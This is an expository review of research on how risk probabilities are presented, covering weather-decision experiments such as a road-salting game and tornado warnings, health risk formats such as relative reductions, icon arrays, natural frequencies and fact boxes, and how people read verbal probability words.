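Players who saw the chance of freezing, in either form, made significantly better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. With accurate forecasts, they salted less often on nights below the threshold (16%, compared with 26% for the other two groups) and more often on nights above it (77%, compared with 70%).

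However, the benefit appeared only among the 150 players in the table, who saw the accurate forecasts first. Another 134 saw the bad forecasts first, and among them the format made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved.

No group played well, either. With the doubled error, the chance of ice was at least 26% every night, so the best policy was always to salt. On the other nights, always salting would have cost only $76 a night more than perfect play. Every group did worse than that on average, and many players had run out of money by the fourth month. When LeClerc asked about their strategy, only 2 of the 155 players who saw a chance of freezing mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Among players who reported a threshold for salting, the average was 31% for those who had seen percentages and 27 days in 100 for those who had seen days.

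Such thresholds lead to worse decisions when even a fairly small risk justifies action. When the chance of ice was between 17% and 23%, players who saw percentages left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

The prize rules may explain some of this gambling. Players earned one real dollar for every $1,000 of play money they had left above $24,000. The safe policy of salting on all 120 nights left exactly $24,000, so it earned nothing, the same as gambling and losing. A choice that was too risky in play money may therefore have been sensible in real money. The prize rules can't explain the differences between formats, because every group played for the same prizes.

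### Advice with and without a number

The players with the computer's advice could have played perfectly by following it, but they did statistically no better than players who saw only the temperature. On average they followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it. LeClerc suspected that they stopped because the advice looked wasteful. In the accurate half of the forecasts, the computer recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those.

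A second experiment, with 169 students, tested whether an explanation would help. One group read the arithmetic behind the 17% threshold. Another read that salting unnecessarily on some nights pays off in the long run. Neither explanation improved the expected value of the players' decisions or their trust in the forecasts. Plain advice reduced the share of wrong choices near the threshold from 41% to 35%, but mistakes there cost little. At a 20% chance of ice, leaving the roads bare is $200 worse on average than salting, while at 45% it is $1,700 worse.

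The third experiment added the chance of freezing to the advice. Its 178 students had an expected cost of $1,034 a night with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and days out of 100, and $1,121 with the temperature only. Advice with a percentage had the largest advantage over the temperature alone of any format in the series, at $87 a night, compared with $49 for a percentage without advice in the first experiment.

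But these two figures come from different groups of students, and partly from different nights. None of the three experiments directly compared advice plus a percentage with a percentage alone, so it is unclear how much the advice contributed.

LeClerc suggests that people ignored advice given without a probability because it was based on someone else's tolerance for risk, whereas a probability let them apply their own. This is a good argument for including probabilities in public forecasts, because readers, like the stallholders, have different thresholds. It is a less convincing explanation of how people played the game, where everyone had the same costs and the players' own thresholds were mostly worse than the computer's.

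### False alarms

When protection costs little and the loss is large, good advice will often seem mistaken. Someone who always protects at a 20% chance of ice will do so unnecessarily four times out of five. Forecasters worry that people stop listening after many such false alarms, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect. Forecasters could respond by warning less often or by stating the probability. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared these two remedies.

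The researchers shortened the game to 60 nights and cut the penalty to $5,000, which raised the threshold for applying salt to a 20% chance of freezing. They divided 388 students among nine groups. Eight groups were advised to apply salt on nights when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and four of these groups also saw the percentage. The ninth group saw only the temperature and had an expected cost of $1,084 a night.

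| Advice to salt begins at | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the percentage saved $59 a night and made players more likely to follow the advice. Trust also rose, but the increase was not quite significant. This is the most direct evidence that a probability makes advice more useful, and adding one doesn't require the forecaster to withhold warnings that are worth heeding.

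The evidence for the cry wolf effect is weaker. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the extra false alarms at the 10% threshold reduced trust, compliance and the quality of decisions, and that the researchers considered the effect moderate. But the share of false alarms rose only from 64% to 68%. At that threshold, the advice was also to salt on 56 of 60 nights, so it distinguished between nights hardly better than Ada's constant 10%. Players may have ignored it for that reason and not because of the false alarms.

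### Watches, warnings and colours

Players in the salting game read one forecast a night, but people in the path of a storm receive a stream of updates. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) tested whether numbers still help in that situation. Each of 489 students faced 40 simulated storms, with seven updates per storm. At every update, the student could take shelter, decide against it, or wait. Students lost 303 points for taking shelter at the first update and 447 at the last. They lost nothing for waiting at the first three updates, then 20 points each time they waited. If a tornado struck when they had not taken shelter, they lost 1,500 points.

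The US National Weather Service issues a "watch" when tornadoes are possible and a "warning" when one is imminent or occurring. One group of students received these alerts. Each of the others saw a green, yellow or orange bar, an exact percentage, a range of percentages, or a coloured bar with a range. The chance of a strike never exceeded 40%. Gulacsik's team set the categories to match the best choice, so students who treated them as instructions would have made no mistakes. No alert or a green bar meant a chance below 13%, when students should decide against shelter. A watch or a yellow bar meant 13% to 24%, when they should wait, and a warning or an orange bar meant 25% or more, when they should shelter.

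The group given exact percentages made significantly better decisions than the watch-and-warning group or the colour group, but the difference was small. It took shelter in 26% of storms, compared with 37% for the watch-and-warning group and 36% for the colour group, which both often sheltered unnecessarily. Its average shortfall was 4.1 points a storm, compared with 6.7 for the watch-and-warning group. Over 40 storms, that is a difference of about 100 points, worth roughly 7 cents in prize money. The percentage group also decided about a third of an update too late, while the watch-and-warning group decided too early by about as much.

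The formats had a greater effect on understanding. At each update, players marked the chance of a strike on a line from "impossible" to "certain". When the true chance was between 25% and 40%, their marks were on average 42 points too high with colours, 34 with warnings and 18 with exact percentages. Players overestimated even a percentage they had just read, perhaps because they were partly marking how alarming it felt.

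Colours also led people to confuse how likely a tornado was with how severe it would be. Players were told that every storm had the same wind speeds, yet their ratings of likelihood and damage were correlated, on average at 0.79 in the colour group and 0.58 in the percentage group. This confusion resembles the deterministic construal error, and weather maps encourage it by using colour to show heavy rain and strong wind. It could be dangerous when a violent storm is unlikely, because people may take green to mean that the storm would do little damage.

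*The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, a conference paper on an experiment with online workers, also found that colours led people to overestimate likelihood and confuse it with severity. People may not even understand the order of the colours. Gulacsik and colleagues cite a study of the former US terrorism alert scale in which 58% of participants ranked its colours differently from the government. But they also cite an experiment with wildfire maps in which colour coding improved decisions under time pressure, so colour may help when people have only seconds to decide.

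Trust was highest with exact percentages, at 50 on a 100-point scale, and lowest with colours, at 43. Trust with watches and warnings, the alerts now in use, fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore shows that people trust percentages more than colours, but not that they trust percentages more than current alerts.

### Where to draw the boundary of a warning

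A US tornado warning outlines an area on a map but doesn't show how the chance of a tornado varies within it. In two experiments reported in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024) compared the plain outline with five formats that also showed this chance, two in colour and three with numbers alone. The probabilistic formats improved people's trust and their understanding of the likelihood.

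The effect of the probabilities on decisions depended on where the boundary was. When it was at a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made more correct shelter decisions where the chance was high, but fewer correct ones where it was low. Overall, their decisions were no better or worse, measured by expected value, than those of people who saw the plain outline. When the boundary was at about 30%, people who saw probabilities made better decisions overall.

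Two neighbouring towns might both lie inside the 10% boundary, one with a 12% chance of a tornado and the other with a 60% chance. An outline without numbers gives residents of both the same reason to shelter. When they see the numbers, more people in the second town shelter, but many in the first decide that 12% is low and stay at home, which is a mistake if sheltering is worthwhile from 10%. With a 30% boundary, the first town would be outside the warning and nobody would expect its residents to shelter. Thirty percent is also close to the thresholds that players in the salting game reported, which may be why numbers improved decisions in that game.

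The team also interviewed people with experience of tornadoes, who said they would not shelter at a 10% chance but would look for more information and share it with others. This seems a reasonable response to a low probability, though it would often count as a mistake in an experiment where people can only choose to shelter or stay.

### Does the format of the probability matter?

Percentages and days out of 100 worked about equally well in the salting game. Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts*, found no consistent difference in decisions among four other formats: a sentence, a spaghetti plot (which draws a separate line for each possible outcome), a fan plot and a box plot. They asked 138 people, 79 of them forecasters or academics, to choose a ship to carry vegetables across an icy strait. A small ship cost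 £1,000 and could break ice up to 1 metre thick, while a large one cost £5,000 and could break up to 5 metres. If the ice was too thick for the small ship, spoiled vegetables cost another £8,000. The chance of ice thicker than 1 metre was 30%, 50% or 70%.

This is weak evidence that the format doesn't matter. Out of three decisions, experts got 1.81 right on average and the others 1.67, while tossing a coin would have got 1.5. No money was at stake, and nobody learned how thick the ice turned out to be. The marking is also questionable. Mulder and colleagues put the threshold at 56%, dividing the price of the large ship by the full cost of a failed crossing (5,000/9,000). But the company has to pay for a ship in any case, so the large one costs only £4,000 extra, and the threshold is 4,000/8,000, or 50%. Neither ship was therefore the wrong choice when the forecast was exactly 50%. And because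 all four formats showed uncertainty, the experiment did not test whether showing it helps.

The format did change how uncertain the forecast seemed. People expected the widest range of thicknesses after seeing the spaghetti plot, averaging 1.9 metres from minimum to maximum. They expected the narrowest range after reading the sentence, which gave no thickness apart from the 1-metre limit.

*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion from a living systematic review, which researchers update as new studies appear. It concludes that average people can understand and use probabilities, and that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them appropriately. The misread colours show why this condition is necessary, but the condition also makes the conclusion hard to disprove, because one can blame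 any failure on the presentation. To be useful to a forecaster, the claim needs to specify which presentations are appropriate for which decisions.

People don't seem to need a university education to benefit from numerical forecasts. Gulacsik and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Grounds and Joslyn in which numerical probabilities helped people with a high school education or less as much as they helped graduates. Grounds's 2016 dissertation, *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, examined whether cognitive and demographic differences affect how well people use such forecasts. Mulder and colleagues cite one study in which numeracy, or skill with numbers, affected people's decisions and another in which it did not.

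In a 2026 review drawing on 25 years of research, the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, argued for putting probabilities at the centre of its forecasts. Ken Mylne, who wrote the review, rejects the common assumption that probabilities confuse people and undermine their confidence in a forecast. The service already runs its model 20 to 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, although a traditional television forecast shows only one outcome. The share of runs with rain gives an estimate of the chance of rain.

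The service now uses probabilistic data across its website and app. It has also suggested showing the chance of rain as a pie chart, a combined rain-and-dry symbol, or a row of ten weather symbols, some showing rain. The review reports no new experiment, so it can't establish whether these displays would improve decisions. A hurried reader might also repeat an old mistake and take the row of ten symbols for a forecast of ten successive hours.

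### From play money to real storms

Most of this evidence comes from Joslyn's laboratory and its collaborators. The typical participant was a 19-year-old psychology student playing for a few dollars. The study of education suggests that the results are not limited to students, but it doesn't address a larger difference between the games and real life. Players in the salting game made up to 120 similar decisions and saw the result of each, while a family may face an evacuation order once in a decade.

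LeClerc came closest to that situation in an experiment with 294 students. They played the salting game for 60 nights with an added danger, a drop to 0°F (−18°C) or below. A special salt that protected the roads from such cold cost $2,000 a night. Students who didn't buy it risked a $12,000 penalty, so the threshold was again about 17%. The danger was serious on only one night, when the chance of such cold was 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%, depending on the group. All the students saw the expected temperature. Some also saw the percentage, and others saw how many times greater the odds were than on a typical winter night (13.5 times, for example). The table shows how many bought the special salt.

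| Chance of extreme cold | Temperature only | With percentage | With relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

The students who saw percentages made the best decisions on the other nights but the worst on the night of extreme danger. When the chance was 31%, nearly twice the threshold, 71% of them left the roads unprotected, compared with 17% of those who saw only the temperature. An expected low of 2°F is alarming, but a percentage beside it seems to have reassured people that the worst probably wouldn't happen. Far more people acted when they saw relative odds, including 41% of those for whom the chance was only 10%, too low to make the special salt worth buying. Each group had only about two dozen people, who each made this decision once, but the differences between formats are too large to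 be explained by chance.

The laboratory results should therefore carry over best to people such as road managers, fruit growers and shippers, who make the same decision many times a season and know roughly what a mistake costs. Even they may need help setting a threshold, as the German road-crew planners did. For a rare disaster, a percentage alone could do harm. Combining it with advice is promising, but LeClerc did not test the combination on the night of extreme cold.

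Field studies show how often people ignore ordinary warnings. LeClerc reports that 40% of residents defied mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, and that only a third of those interviewed in New York's lowest-lying zone left before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Gulacsik and colleagues describe a study of tornado seasons from 2008 to 2010 in which people inside a warned area were no more likely to take shelter than others in the same county. These studies did not compare people who received a probability with people who didn't, so they don't show that a probability would have helped. Some residents also had reasons for staying that no forecast could change.

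Field evidence on false alarms is mixed. Gulacsik and colleagues cite research that links higher rates of false tornado warnings to more casualties later. LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricane evacuations which found that most people who had left home unnecessarily would evacuate again.

Experiments during real storms are rare. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports one that compared standard warnings, which describe only the weather, with warnings that also describe its likely impact. The added information did not lead more people to change their behaviour. People responded more when the event was expected sooner after the warning. The researchers took this as a sign that fear of an imminent threat drives action. If so, experiments using games in which nobody is afraid may overstate how much the wording of a warning matters in a storm.

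## Which numerical formats help patients understand risks and choose?

Players in the salting game made the same decision night after night, but a patient offered a drug usually decides once and never learns what would have happened otherwise. The patient therefore depends heavily on how a doctor or leaflet describes the risk, and there are many correct ways to describe it.

The most thorough evidence on these descriptions comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a group of systematic reviews published in 2025 by researchers at Vanderbilt, Columbia, Michigan and other American universities. The team found 316 articles, published up to 2020, on presenting health probabilities to people without medical training. It graded the evidence for each comparison of formats as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient. A strong grade means that good experiments agree, sometimes as few as two, even if the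 effect is small.

### One drug, seven descriptions

Suppose 4 in 100 people have a heart attack within ten years, and a daily drug lowers this to 3 in 100. Each row of the table describes the same benefit.

| Format | Description |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | 4 in 100 people without the drug, 3 in 100 with it |
| Percentages | 4% without the drug, 3% with it |
| Relative risk reduction | The drug cuts the risk by 25% |
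| Absolute risk reduction | The drug cuts the risk by 1 percentage point |
| Number needed to treat | 100 people must take the drug for ten years to prevent one heart attack |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 25 without the drug, about 1 in 33 with it |
| Icon array | Two grids of 100 small figures, with 4 coloured in one and 3 in the other |

The absolute reduction is the difference between the two risks, and the number needed to treat is 1 divided by that difference (1/0.01 = 100). The relative reduction, as Bodemer (2014) defines it, is the difference divided by the baseline risk, which is the risk without treatment. Here that is 1/4, or 25%. The relative reduction doesn't show the baseline risk, so 25% could also describe a fall from 40 to 30 in 100, where the number needed to treat is 10, or from 4 to 3 in 10,000, where it is 10,000.

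A patient needs the absolute reduction to decide whether the drug is worth taking, because "25%" alone doesn't show whether the benefit is large enough. In the cost-loss model, the drug's price and inconvenience are the cost, and the heart attack is the loss. Someone who considers a heart attack 200 times as bad as ten years of tablets has a threshold of 1/200, or half a percentage point, so a reduction of one point is enough. For someone who considers it 50 times as bad, the threshold is two points and the drug isn't worth taking.

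The relative figure is nevertheless the most persuasive of the common formats. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that, compared with a pair of risks, the relative figure makes a treatment seem more effective and makes people more willing to have it. Of 17 findings on willingness, 14 showed greater willingness with the relative figure and 3 showed no significant difference. The number needed to treat was less persuasive than most other formats in six of seven findings. Readers may take "25%" to mean that the drug helps a quarter of the people who take it, while "100 people must take the drug" draws attention to the 99 it won't help.

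A relative figure raises patients' willingness whether or not the benefit justifies the trouble, so greater willingness doesn't mean better judgement. Benda and colleagues stress that they recorded whether a format made an effect seem larger, not whether the impression was accurate. According to Rolison, the public understands relative risk reduction poorly. The number needed to treat expresses the patient's trade-off most directly, but it isn't a good replacement. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues report in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025) that people given this number, alone or with other figures, answered fewer calculation questions correctly.

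The way a leaflet describes side effects can bias the comparison further. Suppose the drug raises the share of people with stomach pain from 10 to 13 in 100. Moderate evidence shows that readers worry less about "3 more people in 100", added to a baseline of 10, than about the pair "10 in 100 and 13 in 100". A leaflet that lists 25% fewer heart attacks and stomach pain in 3 more people per 100 is accurate, but it makes the drug look better than it is because only the benefit is a relative figure. The relative increase in stomach pain is 30%. In absolute terms, 100 people who take the drug have one fewer heart attack and three more cases of stomach pain. Patients can then consider whether they would mind a heart attack more than three times as much as stomach pain.

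Framing also affects willingness to accept a treatment. People are more likely to accept it when told that it lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 4% to 3% than when told that it raises the chance of avoiding that outcome from 96% to 97%. Benda and colleagues grade this evidence as strong, although one small experiment found no effect.

Some risk calculators give a "heart age" instead of a probability, such as 60 for a 50-year-old with a high risk of heart disease. The reviews describe research by Bonner and colleagues which found that people remembered their heart age better than percentages after two weeks. But they trusted it less, and it made no difference to what they intended to do.

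### Pictures of the people affected

An icon array shows the size of the whole group as well as the number of people affected. Some designers draw only the 4 and 3 people affected and leave out the 96 and 97 who stay well. Readers then see one row that is a quarter shorter than the other, which is a picture of the relative reduction. Strong evidence shows that these numerator-only pictures, like relative reductions given as numbers, make treatments seem more effective and people more willing to use them.

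Okan (2019) tested such pictures with risks from 0.1% to 40%. The pictures influenced people less when the risk was large or the reduction was small. But people who saw only the affected figures understood the size of the risk less well, however large it was.

Full icon arrays are fairer, since adding them to a pair of numbers doesn't generally change how effective a treatment seems. Moderate evidence does suggest that they make people somewhat more willing to act than numbers alone. Readers remember arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks. They can also more easily tell which risk is larger when the coloured figures are grouped than when they are scattered.

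Patients' preferences are a poor guide to which formats help them. People consistently prefer bar charts to icon arrays for comparing two risks, but neither is clearly better for understanding. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found medical information easier to understand as icons than as written frequencies, but the format had no significant effect on their recommendations. In a breast cancer scenario, the average recommendation scores were 7.35 with icons and 7.34 with frequencies.

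### Shared denominators and "1 in X"

Readers can compare 4 in 100 with 3 in 100 just by comparing 4 with 3. With 1 in 25 and 1 in 33, the smaller risk has the larger number, and few people could calculate the difference between the risks in their heads.

Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate with frequencies more accurately when the denominators match. Benda and colleagues found equally strong evidence that people can work out a difference more easily from frequencies out of 100 or 1,000 than from "1 in X" or percentages. The evidence against "1 in X" is weaker when people only have to pick the larger risk, because two good experiments found that they did better with a shared denominator, but two others found no difference. In one experiment on ranking several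 diseases from least to most common, people did poorly when the denominators varied, and adding icons didn't help.

Writing a single risk as "1 in X" also makes it seem larger. Ancker and colleagues collected 22 findings on this effect, and in 16 of them people considered a risk greater, or worried about it more, when they read it as "1 in X". "4%" and "4 in 100" seem about equally large. The team found at least moderate evidence that the "1 in X" format affects what people do or intend to do, which they found for few other formats.

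Pighin (2023) describes an experiment in which an option presented as 1 in X attracted more people and larger average donations than one presented in another format. But participants saw the two formats side by side, so they may have been responding to the numbers that varied between the options (the denominators in the 1 in X format and the numerators in the other). The experiment therefore doesn't explain why "1 in 25" seems so large when shown alone.

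### What does a positive test mean?

Screening results are harder to understand because the reader has to combine several probabilities. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses a well-known example about breast cancer, which in percentages looks like this:

- 1% of women of a certain age who go for screening have breast cancer.
- 80% of the women with cancer have a positive mammogram.
- 9.6% of the women without cancer also have a positive mammogram.

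What is the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer? It is tempting to answer 80%, but that is the chance of a positive result for a woman who has cancer. Both are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given another, and reversing the order changes the answer. Bayes' theorem gives the right one:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The chance is therefore about 7.8%. Natural frequencies give the same answer with much less effort. Of 10,000 women screened, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 7.8%.

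The calculation is easier because the counts all come from one group of women, so they already reflect how rare the disease is. Replacing percentages with "out of 100" would not make it easier. "80 out of 100" refers to women with the disease and "9.6 out of 100" to women without it, so the reader would still have to account for the second group being 99 times as large.

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled twenty years of experiments on Bayesian reasoning problems. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that, on average, 4% of people in these experiments answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies helped, but about three-quarters of people still answered incorrectly.

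The success rate with natural frequencies varies with the audience and the problem. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, they raised medical students' success rate from 7% to 45% across four tasks, and from 1% to 59% on one of them. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, they raised managers' success rate from 20% to 39%. A diagram helps further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were correct with natural frequencies in text and 60% with the same counts in a branching tree. The tree also cut the median time from over four and a half minutes to about three.

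Natural frequencies also did better than a format based on odds, which needs only one multiplication. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, which tested 329 students, 36% correctly calculated the chance of disease after one positive test using natural frequencies, compared with 22% using odds. The difference was not significant among psychology students, so the advantage came mainly from medical students.

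Readers may not notice when a format doesn't help them understand. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody could work out what a result meant from percentages, while almost 30% could from natural frequencies. Yet people rated the two versions about equally useful.

Weber and colleagues studied the mistakes people make with natural frequencies and found that many convert them back into probabilities, then struggle with the harder calculation. One explanation they discuss is the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick to a familiar method when a simpler one is available.

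The safest remedy is to do the calculation for the reader: "Of every 100 women with a positive mammogram, about 8 have breast cancer." Benda and colleagues recommend this approach for all health information. But the writer must know how common the disease is in the reader's own group. If 2% of the women had cancer instead of 1%, the answer would be about 15 in 100.

### Matching the format to the task

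The Making Numbers Meaningful team tried to find out which format helps with each way a reader might use a number. The table gives some of its main results on understanding.

| What the reader has to do | What helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find a figure | A table instead of a paragraph | Weak |
| Remember a risk shown as icons | Human figures instead of blocks | Strong |
| Tell whether a personal risk is above average | The average risk beside it | Weak |
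| See which of several icon arrays shows the largest risk | Coloured icons grouped together | Moderate |
| Pick the treatment with the largest effect | Relative reductions instead of absolute ones or numbers needed to treat | Weak |
| Calculate the difference between two risks | Frequencies out of 100 or 1,000, or numbers with a graphic | Strong |

Relative risk reductions can help patients choose between drugs, even though they exaggerate benefits. Two drugs for the same disease share a baseline risk, so the one with the larger relative reduction also has the larger absolute reduction, and patients only have to pick the bigger number. Relative reductions mislead patients who are deciding whether to take either drug.

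Advice about one display may not carry over to another. Strong evidence shows that people find the group with the best survival more easily on a graph of survival over time than on a graph of deaths. The little evidence available on plain percentages suggests the opposite. In one large experiment, people chose the better treatment more often when they read how many patients died rather than how many survived.

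The evidence on most questions is too limited to support any advice. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence for only two statements about how well people understand differences between risks (both are in the last row of the table), and moderate evidence for none. Many studies exist, but they tend to use different graphics, questions and numbers, so few repeat an earlier test. The reviews also found no consistent evidence on which formats for comparing risks people trust most.

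This shortage of comparable studies also makes it hard to recommend formats for people with low numeracy. Numeracy clearly affects calculations, but too few experiments reported results by numeracy in a comparable way for the team to analyse which formats depend on it least.

The evidence on pictures is mixed. Adding icon arrays or bar charts to numbers helps people calculate differences, but people who are already good at reading graphs may benefit most, or may even be the only ones who benefit. Icon arrays can also counter denominator neglect, the habit of noticing how many people are affected and overlooking how large the group is. In one experiment, they reduced this neglect most among people reading in a language other than their own.

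### Fact boxes

A patient choosing a treatment has to weigh its benefits against its harms, so all the figures need to be in one place. A drug fact box puts them in a short table. For the imaginary heart drug it could look like this:

| Within ten years | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 4% | 3% |
| Stomach pain | 10% | 13% |

The title of the box also needs to identify the people these figures describe. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify a reference class. The guide recommends saying instead that every year 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes.

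The American physicians Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, who promoted these boxes, published a large randomised trial in 2011 that compared ways of writing the numbers inside them. People answered questions about the drugs better when the boxes gave percentages than when they gave frequencies or both. This seems to conflict with the finding that frequencies make differences easier to calculate. Percentages may have worked better because a column of them is less cluttered and the denominator is always 100.

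Other trials tested whether the box format itself helps. Brick and colleagues found that people understood benefits and harms better, and calculated differences better, from a fact box than from the same information in sentences. A month later, people remembered very little from either format. A patient who has to decide weeks after an appointment should therefore keep the box.

Mühlbauer and colleagues found that adding instructions on how to read the table in a box improved people's answers about differences between risks but made them worse at finding individual figures. In an experiment on drug advertisements by Sullivan and colleagues, stating which drug had more of each side effect made no difference to understanding.

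### From understanding to choosing

These fact-box results all concern comprehension. Research on how formats affect choices relies mostly on asking people what they would do, and a format that changes their answers may lead them to a worse choice.

Stories about patients can affect which treatment people choose. Benda and colleagues describe an experiment by Ubel and colleagues in which people who saw only the numbers tended to choose the treatment with the highest chance of success. Fewer people chose it when the researchers added anecdotes about individual patients. Telling people that most patients like them chose a treatment can also make them more inclined to choose it, but whether this improves the choice depends on whether those patients chose well and wanted the same things.

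There is little evidence from real choices, as research on joining clinical trials shows. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle, Gillies and colleagues, 2020) found seven experiments on how to present the risks to potential participants. Each included between 50 and 4,885 people, who were all asked about an imaginary trial. The results conflicted on both what improved understanding and what made people willing to join.

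The few studies that followed patients' behaviour give little reason to expect large effects from format alone. Adarkwah and colleagues showed patients their risks in different graphics and found no difference three months later in how well they kept to their medication or lifestyle changes. In a small study, Ruiz and colleagues found that percentages and frequencies led to similar self-reported changes in behaviour.

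Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for a particular decision and the likely outcomes of each. Many also include exercises to help patients work out what matters most to them. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of these aids in 2024. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, the update pooled 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants.

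Decision aids raised knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made people 1.94 times as likely to perceive their risks accurately. The second figure is relative, so the absolute gain depends on how many people perceive their risks accurately without an aid. If 30 in 100 do, about 58 in 100 would with an aid. If only 10 in 100 do, about 19 would, and most people would still be wrong. People who used an aid also felt less conflicted about their decisions, and the review found no evidence that aids increased anxiety or regret.

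These gains don't show which treatments people chose or whether their health improved. Counting how many people accepted a treatment wouldn't measure decision quality either, because many of the decisions have no answer that is right for everyone. A patient who understands that the heart drug prevents one heart attack per 100 people but dreads stomach pain may reasonably turn it down. That patient's risk of a heart attack is then one percentage point higher, so a good decision can look like a failure when judged only by health.

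A better measure is whether patients choose in line with their own values. Decision aids made such choices more common when they included exercises on what mattered to the patient, so clearer probabilities may explain only part of the improvement.

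## Do words such as "likely" serve readers better than numbers?

The fact boxes gave patients their risks as numbers, but many doctors expect patients to struggle with them and instead say that a side effect is "rare" or that a recovery is "likely". These expressions, which psychologists call verbal probabilities, are quick to say and require no arithmetic, but they inform a patient only if the patient and doctor have roughly the same probability in mind.

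### How far apart are the readings?

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how people without medical training interpret words for probability and whether they like them. The average interpretation of "rare" was 7% in one study and 21% in another, while averages for "common" ranged from 34% to 71%. Individual interpretations varied far more, from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so one person can take "rare" to mean a higher probability than another takes "common" to mean.

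European drug leaflets use some of these words with fixed meanings set out in a 1998 European Commission guideline. The table compares those meanings with the interpretations that Andreadis and colleagues collected.

| Word | Official meaning | Average reading | Lowest and highest study average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 7% and 21% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 13% and 23% |
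| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 34% and 71% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 39% and 72% |

People's average estimate for "rare" is 100 times the top of its official range, and their average for "common" is about six times the top of its range. Only the average for "very common" falls within the official range, mainly because that range covers nine-tenths of the scale. In two large studies with a total of 1,053 participants, about 70% of people on average gave a figure outside the official range.

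A leaflet written only in these words would show neither the benefit nor the harm of the imaginary heart drug, even to a reader who had memorised the definitions. The drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%, but both count as "common". It raises the risk of stomach pain from 10% to 13%, but both count as "very common".

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomised trials of leaflets that gave the frequency of side effects in words or numbers. People who read "common" estimated the risk as 35 percentage points higher, on average, than people who read the number. For "rare", the gap was 10 points. Even among people who read the number, only 9% to 50% gave the correct figure afterwards.

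These misreadings affected what people said they would do. People who read words were less willing to take the drug than people who read numbers, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale when the side effect was common and by 0.4 when it was rare. The trials did not measure whether refusing was the wrong choice, but a refusal based on a tenfold overestimate of the risk is poorly informed. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, mostly with imaginary prescriptions, so the effect on real patients may be smaller.

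Experts also disagree about what these words mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, questioned 19 of Scotland's 24 professional avalanche forecasters. The scale these forecasters use says that in some conditions "triggering is likely", meaning that a person crossing a slope is likely to set off an avalanche. When asked how many of 100 such crossings would do so, the forecasters gave answers from 8 to 64, and ten of the 19 said 50 or fewer. For "very likely", the answers ran from 28 to 90, so one forecaster's "very likely" (28) was well below the average answer for "likely" (48).

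Members of the public who answered the same question averaged 50, almost the same as the professionals. But a skier reads a bulletin by one forecaster, and their individual answers may differ by 50 points without either noticing. The lowest answers may have been the most realistic. Ebert and colleagues cite a risk analysis that puts the chance of triggering an avalanche at no more than 10% on days of "high" danger, the level whose description includes "triggering is likely".

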